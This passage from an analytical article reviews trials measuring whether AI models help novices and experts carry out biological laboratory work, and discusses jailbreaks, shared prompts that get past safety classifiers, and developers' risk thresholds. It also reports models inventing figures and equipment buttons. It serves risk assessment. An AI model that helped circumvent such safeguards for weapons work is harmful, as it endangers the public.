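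An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. Everyone had four hours of training in using a language model before learning their group.

Participants had five tasks. The middle three, which the researchers call the core sequence, represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Active Site chose a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came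 from.

The models ran without safety classifiers, and because the tasks were harmless, the models' own training was unlikely to make them refuse. Participants therefore had roughly what an ideal jailbreak would give an attacker, with no jailbreak tax. Since the first link held from the start, the trial was an unusually direct test of the later ones.

The table gives the share of each group that succeeded.

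| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet. If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). No individual task showed a significant difference either, although cell growth came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growth was larger, at 80% with models against 63% without (P = 0.025). That is one favorable result among several comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

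The models seemed to help people get further even when they didn't finish a task. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A statistical analysis that allowed for this put the probability that models improved progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

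### What nine completions can rule out

So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the main result. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the models would have looked slightly helpful. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models cut a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or that they more than doubled it.

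When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that many more people would finish, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

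The trial estimates how often novices finish more precisely than how much models change that rate. Four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%. That excludes the forecasters' 27%, but the trial doesn't exclude their view that models would more than double the rate. It is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence that they added nothing.

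The researchers combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for success at one to help predict success at another. Under that assumption, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped and only a small chance that they helped by more than a factor of 2.6.

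The trial also left out some of the problems a real attacker would face, which made success easier. The team supplied the building, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. But participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, which made success harder. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the models tested, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

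### Wrong advice or unpracticed hands

It matters why the models helped so little, because better models may well give better advice but won't easily make up for a lack of manual skill.

Some of the evidence points to skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. People with models also lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

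The task results suggest otherwise. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Few people, with or without models, could assemble the DNA, which also required choosing the right fragments and materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these choices wrong. People with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

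In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth researcher examined the participants' conversations with the models. The team, at SecureBio and the research organization RAND, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, errors that an experienced biologist might have noticed before ordering anything. A 2026 model got both right.

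Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The cell-growth result partly supports this. But learning one basic technique in a well-stocked laboratory is much easier than completing a whole project, and 94% of the participants failed even the three core tasks.

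### Smaller trials and the gap in chemistry

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favorable result for AI, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein related to insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. According to the laboratory, OpenAI supplied the models.

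Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four with the model and two without, although the paper reports three without. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the completion rates don't measure what a novice could do alone.

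The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had no such button. People generally found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The o1 model mostly did not invent buttons, but its long answers slowed people down.

Chan and colleagues review these trials alongside other studies. An OpenAI test with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 in planning biological threats, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Gains on purely computer-based work have since grown much larger, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that physical execution remains a substantial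 barrier. They also caution against comparing the figures directly, because a written test and a laboratory procedure measure different things.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial on chemistry, which Active Site names as a possible subject for future work. The closest substitute is a planning exercise described in the system card, or safety report, released with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three others only the internet. They worked on plans involving new chemical agents but did not make any. Anthropic reports a significant gain for those with the model, but the comparison group of three was very small.

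The chemists and other expert testers also found errors that would matter in a laboratory. The model made arithmetic mistakes and gave different estimates when asked again. It stated numbers with equal confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them. The only way to tell was to work them out independently, which a chemist can do but a novice usually can't. Only trained chemists could carry out its instructions for larger-scale production.

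### Newer models and robots

The models in the Active Site trial were already out of date when the results appeared. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, wrote that four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

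Scores on those quicker tests have continued to improve. Chan and colleagues report that the best model in the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test scored 43.8%, and Anthropic reports 56% for Mythos 5. Since jailbreaks reduce the strongest models' accuracy only slightly, an attacker with a working prompt would keep most of this improvement.

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so nobody knows how much the models' better answers have improved physical results. The analysis by SecureBio and RAND gives a reason to expect some improvement, at least where people failed because of wrong advice. Chan and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from manufactured DNA. The 2025 trial showed how large the gap can be between accurate guidance and a novice's success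 in following it.

Automation could weaken the physical barrier more directly. In one experiment described in the review, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly using instructions written by a model. In another, an AI-controlled robot grew cells about as well as people did. With a robot, the work doesn't depend on a novice's steady hands, and sensors can detect some failures immediately, much as a hacker can often see right away that an attack on a computer has failed. But an attacker would need access to such a laboratory, where the owner can check who is using the equipment and for what.

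### Why a small gain can still matter

The Active Site researchers call the benefit they estimated modest, which is fair for a student trying to learn a technique but less reassuring when someone is trying to make a weapon that could kill a million people.

Suppose that 100 people try to make such a weapon over a decade, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and that each success kills 1,000,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100,000. If models raise each person's chance by a factor of 1.42, the expected number rises to 142,000, even though nearly every attempt still fails. The 1.42 is an estimate from single harmless tasks and the other figures are invented, so the calculation shows only that AI help could add many expected deaths even when success is rare.

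Five people with neither AI nor a teacher completed all three core tasks after eight weeks. An attacker could practice for years, which would raise the success rate both with and without a model. The danger would therefore be greater, but the model would not necessarily account for more of it.

No trial of practical size can measure a risk this rare. If a model raised the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, two groups of 77 people would almost certainly contain no successes. Researchers must infer such a change from how people perform on easier parts of the work, and the inference becomes less certain the harder the full task is.

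### People who already have the skills

Another reply is that novices mostly fail but were never the main danger. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its members included people with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. Someone with that training may have a laboratory and years of practice but lack knowledge from a neighboring field. If a model can provide that knowledge but refuses to, a shared prompt could get them the only thing they lack.

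The five links show how much this could matter. Take the invented values from the first section but give a novice only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the physical work:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Now suppose that a trained person recognizes correct instructions 90% of the time and completes the work 10% of the time:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018

With these values, one trained attacker poses as much risk as 180 novices. Novices would account for most of the risk if more than 180 of them tried for every trained person who did. This is possible because far more people are untrained than trained, but nobody has reliable figures for either group.

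Trained people should also get more from the same prompt. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a complete novice, who is less able to ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped more in chemistry when users had more scientific expertise. The Active Site trial found no sign that earlier experience in biology changed how much models helped with growing cells, but it was a weak test because all the participants were close to beginners. No controlled laboratory trial seems to have been done with trained people.

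In another exercise described in the Mythos 5 system card, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' missing knowledge.

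The exercise was so small that, if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team used the model, so the exercise couldn't compare them with people who didn't. Each biologist also had a partner who knew how to get good work out of a model, and a copied prompt doesn't provide that help.

An expert may gain little from a jailbroken model because they already know the information or can find it in a journal. Chan and colleagues expect well-resourced states to gain less in relative terms for this reason, although even a small gain could matter more in their hands. The benefit is probably greatest for a capable person or group with one serious gap in their knowledge and no colleague they could safely ask about it.

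Safeguards are also harder to apply to trained people, because their questions resemble ordinary research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make a vaccine. Developers have responded by vetting users before giving them access to the models' most advanced abilities. Vetting helps keep novices out, but a malicious insider at an approved laboratory wouldn't need a jailbreak.

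Recent reports of suspicious use concern organizations more than lone beginners. Enikos' Greek account of a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis describes requests about pathogens to Anthropic's models that seemed to come from state laboratories. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said in the same analysis that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk. He was more concerned about specialized models that learn directly from genetic data.

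### How developers judge the risk now

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

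In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold, though it said this was hard to be sure of. It judged the model to be below the second threshold but called this "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It considered the model weak at producing original ideas and recovering from serious errors. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps.

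Later assessments have reached similar conclusions. In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 above the first threshold and below the second. In September, it did the same for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty" about the second. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, Anthropic judged that the model could give only limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons.

The first threshold describes people much like the participants in the Active Site trial, who were mostly science undergraduates and gained no significant advantage. The two findings are compatible because Mythos 5 is a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and Anthropic applies safeguards unless it has strong evidence that a model can't give this kind of help. The trial would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times out of three, so it doesn't provide that evidence. Righetti also argues that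 companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

The judgment about the second threshold depends on a few experts' opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, points out that the exercises behind it may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Three other experts might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic also couldn't test whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work, so the experts were judging untested plans.

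Anthropic added classifiers for frontier biology research to Fable 5 to protect against the more advanced danger. A shared prompt that got past them could give a trained person help that the weaker fallback model can't provide. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5 in another way, such as by stealing the model's parameters, in which case it wouldn't need a shared prompt.
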